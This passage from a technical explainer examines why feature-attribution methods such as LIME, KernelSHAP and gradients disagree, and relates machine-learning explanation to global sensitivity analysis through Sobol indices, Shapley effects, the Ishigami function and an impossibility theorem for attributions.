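| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of all features, from −1 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order | 0.9 |

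The same two explanations score from 0.25 to 1 depending on the measure of agreement, so a claim that methods agree or disagree means little unless the measure is given. None of the measures can compare a Shapley value with an anchor or a counterfactual, because the measures need a number for every feature.

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients on four data sets:

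- **Criminal risk scores (COMPAS), 7 features.** For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some cases.
- **German loan applications, 20 features.** Disagreement was generally stronger than on the COMPAS data.
- **News sentences, with words as features.** Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Photographs.** LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

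Some of the pattern results simply from the number of features. Two random rankings of seven features put a given feature in the same position one time in seven, while two random rankings of 44 words match on a given word one time in 44. Rank agreement should therefore fall as features are added, even if the methods get no worse. Feature agreement on the COMPAS data could never fall below 0.6, because any two lists of the top five out of seven features must share at least three.

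Other disagreements arise because the methods define importance differently. For example, a score might add 2 points for each year in the job and 0.5 points for each thousand dollars of income. For an applicant with 5 years and $40,000, the gradient is 2 for years and 0.5 for income, so years rank first. KernelSHAP with a baseline of zero gives 10 and 20, so income ranks first. Both are exactly right for this model, which is a plain sum. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in their data. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the case, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other.

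Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement shows a fault in a method only if the explanations share the same output, features, baseline and way of removing features. Otherwise "it would be strange if they agreed". They advise comparing these settings before the results. A single method can also give different explanations if its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that covering parts of a picture with a grey square can highlight different regions depending on the square's size.

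Data scientists had no settled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradients times input in 7%. They commonly cited a method's theory or recent publication, a match with their intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who encountered disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

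More recent interviews suggest that using several methods is still normal. Of 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Some added other methods, mostly to get a different type of explanation or to compare results.

Models that make the same predictions can also have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with matching predictions on 24 data sets. Attributions were similar for models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but much less so for a tree-based model and a linear one. Models can match on the data and still differ on the artificial inputs that the explanation methods use, so this result doesn't contradict implementation invariance.

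### Agreement as evidence

*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. Investigating disagreement is sound advice, but treating agreement as a sign of robustness assumes that the methods would make different mistakes.

Different explanation methods often make the same errors. For example, a model's odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs can distort the results of LIME, KernelSHAP and permutation importance all at once. Methods can also agree without answering the reader's question. A simplified LIME, which fits an additive formula to all eight inputs of the loan rule with equal weights, gives −3/4, −1/4 and −1/4. These values agree perfectly with the Shapley values on all six measures, but the applicant who acts on the top feature is still refused.

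### Averaging and voting

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between methods is to average their credits, or their ranks if the credits have different units. This assumes that the methods estimate the same quantity and that their errors partly cancel. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP meet this assumption, so averaging them reduces the sampling noise.

Averaging the rankings from different explanation methods makes sense only if the methods measure the same thing, and they generally don't. For the score with years and income, the gradient ranks years first because one more year adds more than another thousand dollars. KernelSHAP ranks income first because the applicant's income contributed more points than the years did. Both rankings are correct, but averaging them gives a tie that reflects neither comparison. If more methods are added, the result depends on which ones are included. LIME,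 KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients would all rank income first here because of how they handle the input, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Averaged credits pass the sum test if each method does and the weights stay fixed. Averaged ranks don't, because the ranking for a sum of two models can't be worked out from the rankings for each. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier work finding that combined scores can look better on measures of stability and agreement. But an average lies between the explanations that went into it, so it tends to agree with them whether or not they are correct.

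### Training a model so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. While training a neural network, they penalise it for both wrong predictions and low correlation between two explanations of each prediction. A setting λ determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. They use plain gradients and Integrated Gradients for the explanations because training requires differentiable methods.

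On California housing data with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the training. Accuracy on electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three data sets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

To check that the explanations hadn't become meaningless, the researchers added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 9.1% of cases after the new training, compared with 11.8% after ordinary training. The explanations therefore didn't get worse at ignoring noise, but this is a fairly weak test because a method can ignore random features and still be wrong about the real ones.

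The trained networks were also closer to linear. That can't be the whole reason for the agreement, because another technique made networks similarly linear without improving agreement. The researchers don't claim that agreement makes a model easier to interpret, and they didn't test the explanations on people.

The approach requires that the user can retrain the model and is free to change its predictions, so an applicant or an outside auditor can't use it. It produces explanations that agree about the retrained model but doesn't resolve the disagreement about the original one.

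The loan rule is equivalent to giving 2 points for A and 1 point each for B and C, and approving anyone with at least 3 points. Because the score is a sum, the Shapley value, switching each feature on alone and switching each one off alone all give −2, −1 and −1 for A, B and C. Although the methods agree, the applicant also needs to know the cut-off to see that the 2 points from A alone are not enough for approval.

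### Choosing the region where an explanation must hold

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods all fit a simple model, usually linear, to the original model near the case. They differ in what counts as near and in how they measure the fit's error. SmoothGrad, for example, adds small random amounts to the features and matches the model's slopes, while KernelSHAP uses weighted masks. An anchor is also a simple local model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* describes an anchor as a constant prediction over a box-shaped region, and LIME as an approximately linear one.

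The loan rule illustrates the choice of region. One formula below is fitted to the refused applicant and the three applicants who each differ from that applicant in one condition. The other is fitted to all eight possible applicants, weighted equally, and is −0.25 + 0.75·A + 0.25·B + 0.25·C.

| Conditions met | Rule | Fit to single changes | Fit to all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
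| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first formula is exact for an applicant who can change only one thing but useless for anyone who can change two. The second is more accurate overall but is off by one half when only A changes. No linear formula matches the rule on every input, and even the one with the smallest worst-case error is off by 1/3 on five of the eight.

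Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits in one region, there is another region where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model. The question of which explanation is best therefore has no answer unless a region is specified. If the original model is itself simple enough, though, one explanation can be right everywhere.

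They use that exception to choose between methods, on the principle that a good method should recover a linear model exactly. For continuous features, this favours SmoothGrad and plain gradients, which return the weights, over KernelSHAP and LIME, which return the weights multiplied by the inputs. For yes-or-no features, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and switching off one feature at a time. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, such as the number of dependants.

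The advice for continuous features is less convincing than the theorem. In the earlier example, KernelSHAP gave 10 points to 5 years in the job, and dividing 10 by 5 recovers the weight of 2. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the fitting formula removes the difference. A test on linear models also can't detect that plain gradients fail on a model made of steps.

Their experiments show that a benchmark can't settle the choice either, because the best-performing method depends on how the test alters the inputs. They used each method to rank the features of a life expectancy model, then altered the lowest-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced features with zeros, the methods that multiply or switch inputs did best, but when they added random noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best.

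In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between attributions to interactions and correlated features. They look for regions where the methods agree by splitting the data so that interactions and correlations matter less within each part. For example, in the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal chance, a method that leaves out interactions gives x1 an average effect of zero, while one that includes them gives 3·x1·x2. Among cases with x2 = 1, both methods give 3·x1.

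Splitting loan applicants by whether they meet A puts part of the explanation in the definition of the groups. The lender refuses everyone who doesn't meet A, so every method gives zero to A, B and C within that group. The methods agree, but the reason for the refusal appears only in the group's definition, so a report has to include that definition to explain the refusal.

A reader can't tell how far an explanation applies just from the named region. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation of a complex model reveals nothing definite about the model unless the reader also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby. The fit to single changes, for example, gives zero to every condition. That is correct for this applicant, but the result would be the same if the lender refused everybody.

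## A formula with known sensitivities

Engineers who run simulations want to know which uncertain inputs cause most of the uncertainty in the result. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs over their ranges at once and, in its most common form, divides the variance of the output among them. To check their methods, analysts use formulas whose correct answers they can work out by hand. The most used is the Ishigami function, according to Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*:

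f = sin x1 + 7·sin²x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1

The three inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −π and π. The effect of x1 depends heavily on x3. Raising x1 from −π/2 to π/2 adds 2 to the output if x3 is 0, but 21.5 if x3 is π.

### Splitting a function and its variance

The first step is to split the function by Hoeffding's decomposition:

f = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + …

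The constant f0 is the average output. The *main effect* of xi, fi, is the output averaged over all the other inputs with xi held fixed, minus f0. The interaction between xi and xj, fij, is the output averaged over the remaining inputs with both held fixed, minus f0, fi and fj.

For the Ishigami function, three averages are enough: sin x1 averages 0, sin²x2 averages ½, and x3⁴ averages π⁴/5, or 19.48. The terms are:

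- f0 = 3.5
- f1 = (1 + 0.1·19.48)·sin x1 = 2.95·sin x1
- f2 = 7·sin²x2 − 3.5
- f3 = 0
- f13 = 0.1·(x3⁴ − 19.48)·sin x1

All the other terms are zero. The main effect of x1 includes part of the product x3⁴·sin x1, because x3⁴ is positive on average and so strengthens that effect. The amount included would change if x3 had a narrower range, so the size of an interaction depends on the input distributions as well as the formula.

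Each term averages zero over any one of its inputs. If f1 is multiplied by f13, for example, the product contains the factor x3⁴ − 19.48, which averages zero over x3. The product of any two different terms averages zero in the same way. Squaring f − f0 and averaging therefore leaves only the squares of the separate terms, and the variance of the output is the sum of their variances:

| Term | Variance | Share |
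|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | ½·2.95² = 4.35 | 0.31 |
| Main effect of x2 | 7²/8 = 6.13 | 0.44 |
| Interaction of x1 and x3 | 3.37 | 0.24 |
| Whole function | 13.84 | 1 |

### One function, three rankings

The *first-order Sobol index* of an input is the variance of its main effect divided by the variance of the output. The *total index* also counts every interaction that involves the input. The *Shapley effect*, which the statistician Art Owen proposed in 2014, divides the variance of each interaction equally among the inputs involved.

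| Index | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Shapley effect | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.24 |

The most important input is x2 by the first-order index and x1 by the total index. Their Shapley effects are nearly equal, at 0.436 for x1 and 0.442 for x2. Only the Shapley effects always add up to 1. In *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, Goda (2020) considers this their main advantage for comparing inputs.

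The rankings differ because they suit different decisions. Suppose a laboratory can measure only one input exactly. It should choose x2, because measuring x2 would remove 44% of the variance on average, while measuring x1 would remove only 31%. Sensitivity analysts call this *factor prioritisation*. If the laboratory can measure every input except one, it should include x1, because omitting it would leave 56% of the variance.

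*Factor fixing* is the search for inputs that can be set to a constant without affecting the output. The first-order index of x3 is zero, but its total index of 0.24 is a reason not to fix it. Fixing x3 at 0 reduces the variance of the output from 13.84 to 6.63. Iooss and Prieur point out that Shapley effects also suit factor fixing, because an effect near zero rules out interactions too, but that they don't quite suit prioritisation, because they mix main effects with interactions.

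A Shapley effect differs from an average of the Shapley values that SHAP software reports for single predictions. If the baseline is the whole input distribution, x3 gets a Shapley value of f13/2 in each prediction. Halving a term quarters its variance, so the variance of these values is 0.06 of the output variance, which is half the Shapley effect of x3. A summary based on the spread of Shapley values therefore gives interactions less weight than Shapley effects do.

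### Permutation importance as a total index

A short proof shows that permutation importance measures a total index when the inputs are independent, the outcome is Y = f(x) plus noise, and the model is f itself, so it is as accurate as possible. The noise must average zero and be independent of the inputs.

1. Before the shuffle, the average squared error is the variance of the noise.
2. Shuffling column i replaces xi with a value from another row. In a large data set, this amounts to an independent draw from the same distribution. Call the altered input x′. The average squared error is now the variance of the noise plus the average of (f(x) − f(x′))².
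3. Hold the other inputs fixed. Because the inputs are independent, f(x) and f(x′) are then two independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance.
4. Average over the other inputs. The rise in error is twice the average variance that remains when every input except xi is known.

Once the other inputs are known, only the terms involving xi still vary. The average remaining variance therefore comes from the main effect of xi and all its interactions, and it equals the total index before division by the output variance. For the Ishigami function, shuffling raises the error by 15.4 for x1, 12.3 for x2 and 6.7 for x3.

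If the model g differs from the true function f, the same steps show that the permutation importance of xi is twice the average covariance between g and f as xi varies and the other inputs stay fixed. In the earlier example of a model that overfitted 20 random features, the true function was constant, so the covariance was zero and the permutation importance was too.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove that for an additive function, shuffling a feature raises the error by twice the variance of that feature's own term, even if the features are correlated. With correlation, however, this rise no longer equals twice the feature's total index. In the earlier model that scored applicants by income alone, with a correlation of 0.6 between income and education, shuffling income raised the error by 2, while twice its total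 index is 1.28.

Permutation importance also depends on the software used to compute it. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions of it in four popular packages. The definitions differ in whether they measure the error of each tree or of the whole forest, and in whether they use a separate test set or the rows that a tree didn't see in training. Bénard and colleagues prove that the three converge to different quantities as the data grow, so they can rank the features differently. One package also divides the score by its standard deviation. A feature with no influence can then get a high score, because the standard deviation of its score is close to zero.

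Effect curves are also linked to the indices. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, note that the variance of a partial dependence curve is the first-order index before division by the output variance. The first-order index of x3 is zero, so its partial dependence curve is flat. The single-row (ICE) curves behind it bend upwards for rows where sin x1 is positive and downwards where it is negative. Averaging the variances of these curves gives the undivided total index, for the reason in step 4. Palar and colleagues average the standard deviations instead, which keeps the result in the units of the output and gives x3 an importance of 1.65. They also point out that an index measures how much an input matters but doesn't show whether the output rises steadily or jumps at a threshold, so a designer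 still needs the curves.

### Paired sampling

For most models nobody can do the integrals by hand, so analysts estimate the indices from runs of the model. A standard method works with pairs of random inputs:

1. Draw two independent inputs, x and y, and run the model on both.
2. For each i, make a hybrid that takes its i-th value from y and the rest from x, and run the model on it.
3. Repeat for N pairs.
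4. The hybrid differs from x only in its i-th value. Half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the undivided total index.
5. The hybrid shares only its i-th value with y. The covariance of their outputs over all pairs estimates the variance of the main effect.

With d inputs, this takes N(d + 2) runs, so a model with 20 inputs needs 22,000 runs for 1,000 pairs. The Ishigami function needs fairly large samples even though it has only three inputs. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) reports an estimate of 0.768 from 25,000 runs for the sum of the first-order indices, compared with the exact value of 0.756.

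Calculating Shapley effects directly from their definition would take many more runs, because the definition involves every set of inputs. Goda avoids this by starting at x and switching the inputs to their values in y one at a time, in random order. After each switch, the algorithm calculates half the squared difference between the current output and the output at x, and credits the change in this quantity to the input it has just switched. An input's average credit over many pairs and orders estimates its undivided Shapley effect. For N pairs and d inputs, the algorithm takes N(d + 1) runs. On a test function with ten inputs, its squared error was about a tenth that of an earlier method using about as many runs.

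Goda also tried it on a formula for the strength of a steel-like plate under compression. The formula multiplies three bracketed terms, so its inputs interact. Yet each of the six inputs had a main effect almost equal to its total effect. The inputs varied by only about 3% to 12% around their averages, and over such a small range a product behaves almost like a sum. An explanation that credits each input separately would therefore lose little here.

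### Screening with fewer runs

A simulation that takes a day per run is too slow to run thousands of times. *Morris screening*, which Max Morris proposed in 1991, follows a few random paths through the input space. From a random starting point, the analyst changes one input by a fixed step, runs the model, and divides the change in output by the step. The analyst keeps the new value and changes the next input, until every input has changed once. Each path takes d + 1 runs for d inputs, and analysts usually use 5 to 15 paths.

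For each input, the analyst calculates the mean and standard deviation of these effects. A mean far from zero indicates a strong influence. A large standard deviation means the effect varies across the input space, either because the input interacts with others or because its own effect is curved, and the method can't separate the two causes. Positive and negative effects can cancel out in the mean, as they do for every input of the Ishigami function when the steps are small, so analysts often average the absolute values instead.

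*Derivative-based measures* average the squared slope of the output with respect to each input. They can give an upper bound on the total index. For an input that is uniform over a range of length L, the undivided total index is at most L²/π² times the average squared slope. The Ishigami function shows how loose this can be:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared slope | 7.7 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
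| Upper bound on the total index | 2.2 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Total index | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

No total index can exceed 1, so these bounds are useless. The slopes also rank x1 last, although it has the largest total index. sin²x2 rises and falls twice over its range while sin x1 completes one cycle, so the function is steeper in x2, but the effect of x2 is not proportionally larger. Small slopes are more informative than large ones, because a bound close to zero proves that an input hardly matters.

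### A comparison on a model of metal strength

In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) applied many of these methods to one real model, Preston–Tonks–Wallace (PTW), which calculates the stress in a metal as it deforms. They treated its ten uncertain parameters as independent and fixed the temperature, strain and strain rate.

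| Method | Runs of the model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol indices by FAST, a method based on Fourier analysis | 2 million | Reference values for main and total effects |
| Sobol indices from an emulator | 1,000 | Input 6 alone explains about 70% of the variance, input 3 about 10% and input 7 about 5% |
| Delta indices from an emulator | 1,000 | Inputs 6, 7 and 3 matter most, in that order |
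| Derivative-based measure | 200 | Inputs 4 and 8 have no effect; the bound for input 6 is 1.6 |
| Morris screening | 44 | Input 6 matters most, then 3, with some influence from 7 |
| Definitive screening design | 25 | Inputs 3, 6 and 7 and their interactions with 6 explain 95% of the variance |

An *emulator* is a statistical model that approximates another model with much less computation. Francom and Nachtsheim trained theirs on 1,000 runs of the PTW model and used it to calculate the indices, which matched those from two million runs of the model itself. FAST was unreliable with 1,000 runs, and paired sampling with nearly 1,000 gave very uncertain estimates. The emulator was the most accurate method until tens of thousands of runs were available.

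The *delta index* produced a different order because it doesn't use variance. It is half the area between the output's density curve and the density curve when one input is fixed, averaged over that input's values. Fixing input 3 or 7 can change the shape of the distribution more than its variance. Taking the logarithm of the output changes Sobol indices but not delta indices, so delta indices avoid some of the output-scale problems that arose for credit scores.

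The screening design needed only 25 runs, but it worked because of the shape of the PTW model. It tries only the lowest, middle and highest value of each input, then fits a formula with linear terms, squares and products of pairs of inputs. For the Ishigami function, those values are −π, 0 and π. The sine of each is 0, so every run would return 0, and the analyst would conclude that no input matters. The PTW model changes more smoothly and depends mostly on one input, so success on it is weak evidence that methods using few runs would find the right inputs in a model with sharp bends or many interactions.

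### Sobol indices for an image classifier

An image has thousands of correlated pixels, so it makes little sense to treat each one as an independent input. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) used inputs that they could vary independently: brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees and tilt of up to 20 degrees. They altered one photograph of a weld in these ways to make 1,000 versions, and a neural network trained to recognise welding defects classified each one. The researchers converted the network's probabilities to log-odds, fitted a polynomial emulator, and calculated the sensitivity indices from the emulator.

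| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.37 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.11 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.03 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

Tilt has a total index of 0.69, so a factory that wants reliable classifications should first fix the angle of its camera. Interactions account for 35% of the variance, so testing the network on one alteration at a time would miss much of it. However, the results describe a single photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether other images would give similar indices. The indices also depend on the range allowed for each alteration, so allowing 40 degrees of tilt could change all of them.

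In a second experiment, they photographed a car emblem under 100 combinations of brightness and rotation and tested a classifier from BMW's factories. The interaction between brightness and rotation was the largest component, at 0.403. The emulator's relative error was 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld, so small differences between the indices in this experiment mean little.

### Groups, sums and chains

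Sobol indices pass the regrouping test if the inputs are independent. A group's index is the share of variance that knowing all its members would remove. For x1 and x3 together, this is the main effect of x1 plus the interaction, or 0.56. The index is the same whether the software stores the two inputs in one column or two, and whether it stores x3 or its cube, because the information is the same.

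The indices of the members don't determine the index of the group, though. The total indices of x1 and x3 add up to 0.80 because both include the interaction between them. Similarly, the permutation importances of x1 and x3 add up to 22.2, but shuffling the two together raises the error by only 15.4, as much as shuffling x1 alone. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) proves that a group's permutation importance equals the sum of its members' if the group's part of the function is additive and its members are independent.

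Shapley effects can fail the regrouping test. The effects of x1 and x3 add up to the correct 0.56 only because x2 doesn't interact with either. For a product of three independent inputs that each average zero, merging two of them lowers their combined share from two thirds to one half, as it did for Shapley values.

Indices fail the **sum test** in general, because variances don't add unless the parts vary independently. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent with variance 1. The index of x1 is one half in both x1 + x2 and x2 − x1. The sum of these models is 2·x2, in which the index of x1 is zero. The indices of the two models aren't enough to predict this.

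The Ishigami function shows the same problem. The variances of its three written terms are 0.5, 6.13 and 5.27, which add up to 11.9 instead of 13.84. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) gives a variance formula with a fourth part, 0.1·π⁴/5 = 1.95, which supplies the difference and comes from the covariance of the two terms that contain sin x1. The terms of the decomposition do pass the sum test, since x1 and −x1 cancel. Someone who knows the parts of a sum should therefore add the terms before calculating variances. If the parts use separate, independent inputs, their indices carry over to the sum unchanged, as long as they aren't divided by the total variance.

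Sensitivity indices are even harder to combine across a chain of models. Let x1 and x2 each be −1 or 1 with equal chance. A first model adds them, so each has an index of one half and there is no interaction. A second model squares the sum, giving 2 + 2·x1·x2. Both first-order indices are now zero, and both total indices are 1. The final output depends only on the sum, but no rule that multiplies or divides indices could derive the second model's results from the first's. A strictly increasing last step, such as converting log-odds to a probability, leaves delta indices unchanged, but squaring is not strictly increasing here.

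Applying a yes-or-no cut-off as the last step also changes the indices. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026), the output of interest is whether a system fails, meaning that a simulated quantity exceeds a limit. An input can contribute little to the variance of that quantity and still account for most of the failures, so engineers have to calculate separate indices for failure.

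### When the inputs are dependent

If the inputs depend on one another, the terms of the decomposition no longer have products that average zero, and the split is no longer unique. The consequences are easy to see in the model that scores applicants by income alone. Iooss and Prieur study the same model in general form, with two normally distributed inputs and a correlation of ρ. For ρ = 0.6, their formulas give:

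| Index | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1 | ρ² = 0.36 |
| Total | 1 − ρ² = 0.64 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 1 − ρ²/2 = 0.82 | ρ²/2 = 0.18 |

The total index of income is now smaller than its first-order index, which can't happen with independent inputs. Each index still has a meaning. The first-order index is the share of variance that learning the input would remove. The total index is the share that remains when all the other inputs are known, as *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes. Together they correctly show that the model doesn't need education, but that education carries information about something the model uses. We couldn't distinguish this from a small direct effect using only education's Shapley effect of 0.18.

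Researchers have tried to repair the decomposition itself. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) includes covariances between terms and tests the result on a variant of the Ishigami function, where the older indices added up to more than 1. But the new indices can be negative, so they are hard to read as shares. According to *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), the method also requires conditions that fail even for correlated normal inputs.

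Shapley effects have become a popular alternative because they are never negative and still add up to 1. Iooss and Prieur correlated x1 and x3 in the Ishigami function and found that their Shapley effects moved closer together as the correlation grew. The calculation took about 730,000 evaluations, but an emulator trained on 200 runs gave satisfactory estimates. Monteiro and colleagues extended Shapley effects to failures in systems with more than ten dependent inputs, where earlier methods stop working. Their method needs only a sample of failing cases, which engineers already have from estimating the probability of failure, and it provides error bounds without further runs. They acknowledge that Shapley effects mix interaction with dependence and, like conditional Shapley values, can assign importance to an input that has no effect on the output.

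For random forests, Bénard and colleagues choose the total index instead. Their *Sobol-MDA* estimates how much accuracy a forest would lose if it were retrained without a feature, but doesn't require retraining. It found relevant features better than competing scores on simulated and real data. Like other scores based on refitting, it is suited to finding a short list of features that predicts well, but not to finding every feature related to the outcome.

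### Explanation as a branch of sensitivity analysis

Scholbeck and colleagues claim that machine-learning explanation is a form of sensitivity analysis, partly because the formulas are similar and partly because they describe all of machine learning as a system of connected functions. One function takes data and training settings and produces a model, and another takes that model, more data and the settings of an explanation method and produces an explanation. Users can apply sensitivity analysis to any link in this system. For example, they could treat LIME's width setting as an input and measure how much of the variation in its explanations is due to that setting.

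The identities above support the claim for global methods. With independent inputs, permutation importance and partial dependence measure quantities that sensitivity analysts had already defined. The claim is less informative for explanations of single predictions. A counterfactual describes how the output responds to the inputs, but no sensitivity index tells an applicant which changes would get a loan approved. This is partly because the two serve different purposes. An engineer who doesn't know the exact strength of a steel beam wants to reduce the variance of a prediction. An applicant's income isn't uncertain, and the applicant has little interest in the variance across all applicants.

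Sensitivity analysts usually choose a purpose first, such as factor fixing, and then an index that suits it. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that in machine learning, the method often determines what "importance" means, so scores from different methods can't be compared. Analysts of simulations also tend to work in stages, using Morris screening to discard inputs before they run the simulation thousands of times to compute Sobol indices. They have grouped inputs for decades and have procedures for simulations that crash halfway through. Some of this experience comes from regulation, since the European Union requires sensitivity analysis in policy assessments.

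In return, machine learning provides better emulators, and its researchers have had to develop methods for dependent features. But Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, find that research on emulators and research on explanation have developed largely separately. An engineer who trains an emulator to save computing time ends up with a second black box, and explaining the emulator shows how the simulation behaves only to the extent that the emulator imitates it correctly.

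## A neural network questioned about one input

A sensitivity index describes a model over its whole input range. Users often want to know only whether the output for a single input would rise if one feature rose a little.

The one-feature model f(x) = 2x² − x predicts 1 at x = 1. Over a baseline spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, x² averages 0.75 and x averages 0, so the average output is 1.5 and the Shapley value of x is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But the slope of f is 4x − 1, which is +3 at x = 1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 1.32. Someone who took the negative attribution to mean that increasing x lowers the output would be wrong.

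The −0.5 follows from completeness. With only one feature, its attribution must equal the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline average. Every complete method therefore returns −0.5 here, which shows only that the prediction is below average.

*Integrated gradients*, for example, uses only slopes. It averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline value to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance. With one feature, the product is the change in output. Averaged over the baseline, it is again −0.5.

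| Method | Result at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, or integrated gradients averaged over the baseline | −0.5 |
| Straight line fitted over the whole baseline range | −1 |
| Straight line fitted between 0.9 and 1.1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 3 |
| SmoothGrad, with noise centred on zero | 3 |

The explanation depends heavily on the region over which the line is fitted, as Han and colleagues argued for attribution methods in general. When LIME is run without binning the features, the slope of its line moves from −1 towards 3 as the kernel width shrinks.

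Even for a straight line, the sign of an attribution can mislead readers about the slope. The model f = x always rises, yet its attribution at x = −1 is −1 because the input is below average. Dividing the attribution by the input's difference from the average recovers the slope of a straight line. For 2x² − x at x = 1, that difference is 1, so the attribution stays at −0.5.

### The impossibility theorem

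*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that no complete and linear method can be relied on to answer this question. The paper defines completeness in the usual way, but its linearity condition is weaker than the Shapley axiom. This condition applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, and requires each feature to get the attribution that its function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear in this sense.

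The theorem also assumes that the baseline sometimes supplies values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and that the model comes from a moderately rich class, so that its behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Functions made of joined straight segments are rich enough, and neural networks can produce them.

Anyone who uses attributions to predict whether the output will rise or fall needs a rule for reading them, such as "positive means it rises". Any such rule has one success rate on the rising model it handles worst and another on the falling model it handles worst. Under the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1. A person who ignores the explanation and randomly answers "rises" 70% of the time gets rates of 0.7 and 0.3, which also add up to 1, so the explanation can't guarantee any improvement on random guessing.

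The line g = 1.5 − 0.5x shows why. At x = 1 it gives 1, and its baseline average is 1.5, so its attribution is −0.5, the same as f's. But g falls where f rises. Someone who knows the input, the baseline, the prediction and the attribution can't tell which of the two models produced them.

The general proof builds such models to order:

1. Choose how the output should change near the input as each feature changes. Separately, choose any attribution for each feature.
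2. For each feature, draw a curve with the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood. Outside it, raise or lower the curve until its value at the input exceeds its baseline average by exactly the chosen attribution.
3. Add up the curves. Completeness and linearity force the method to return the chosen attributions.

Any set of attributions is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input. The construction uses only sums of one-feature curves, the models that marginal Shapley values fit exactly, so an explanation can fit a model's structure perfectly and still not show how the model behaves near the input.

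The same problem arises if the user wants to know whether the output depends on the feature near the input. At x = 0.25 the slope of 2x² − x is zero, but the attribution is −1.63, its lowest value. Near x = 1.15 the attribution is zero even though the slope is 3.6.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem occurs with simple functions. For a family of polynomials that includes 2x² − x, with a baseline that averages zero, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For 2x² − x itself, the sign is wrong for 58% of inputs drawn from the same range as the baseline.

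SHAP satisfies the theorem's conditions, and the theorem shows that satisfying them doesn't help with this task. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

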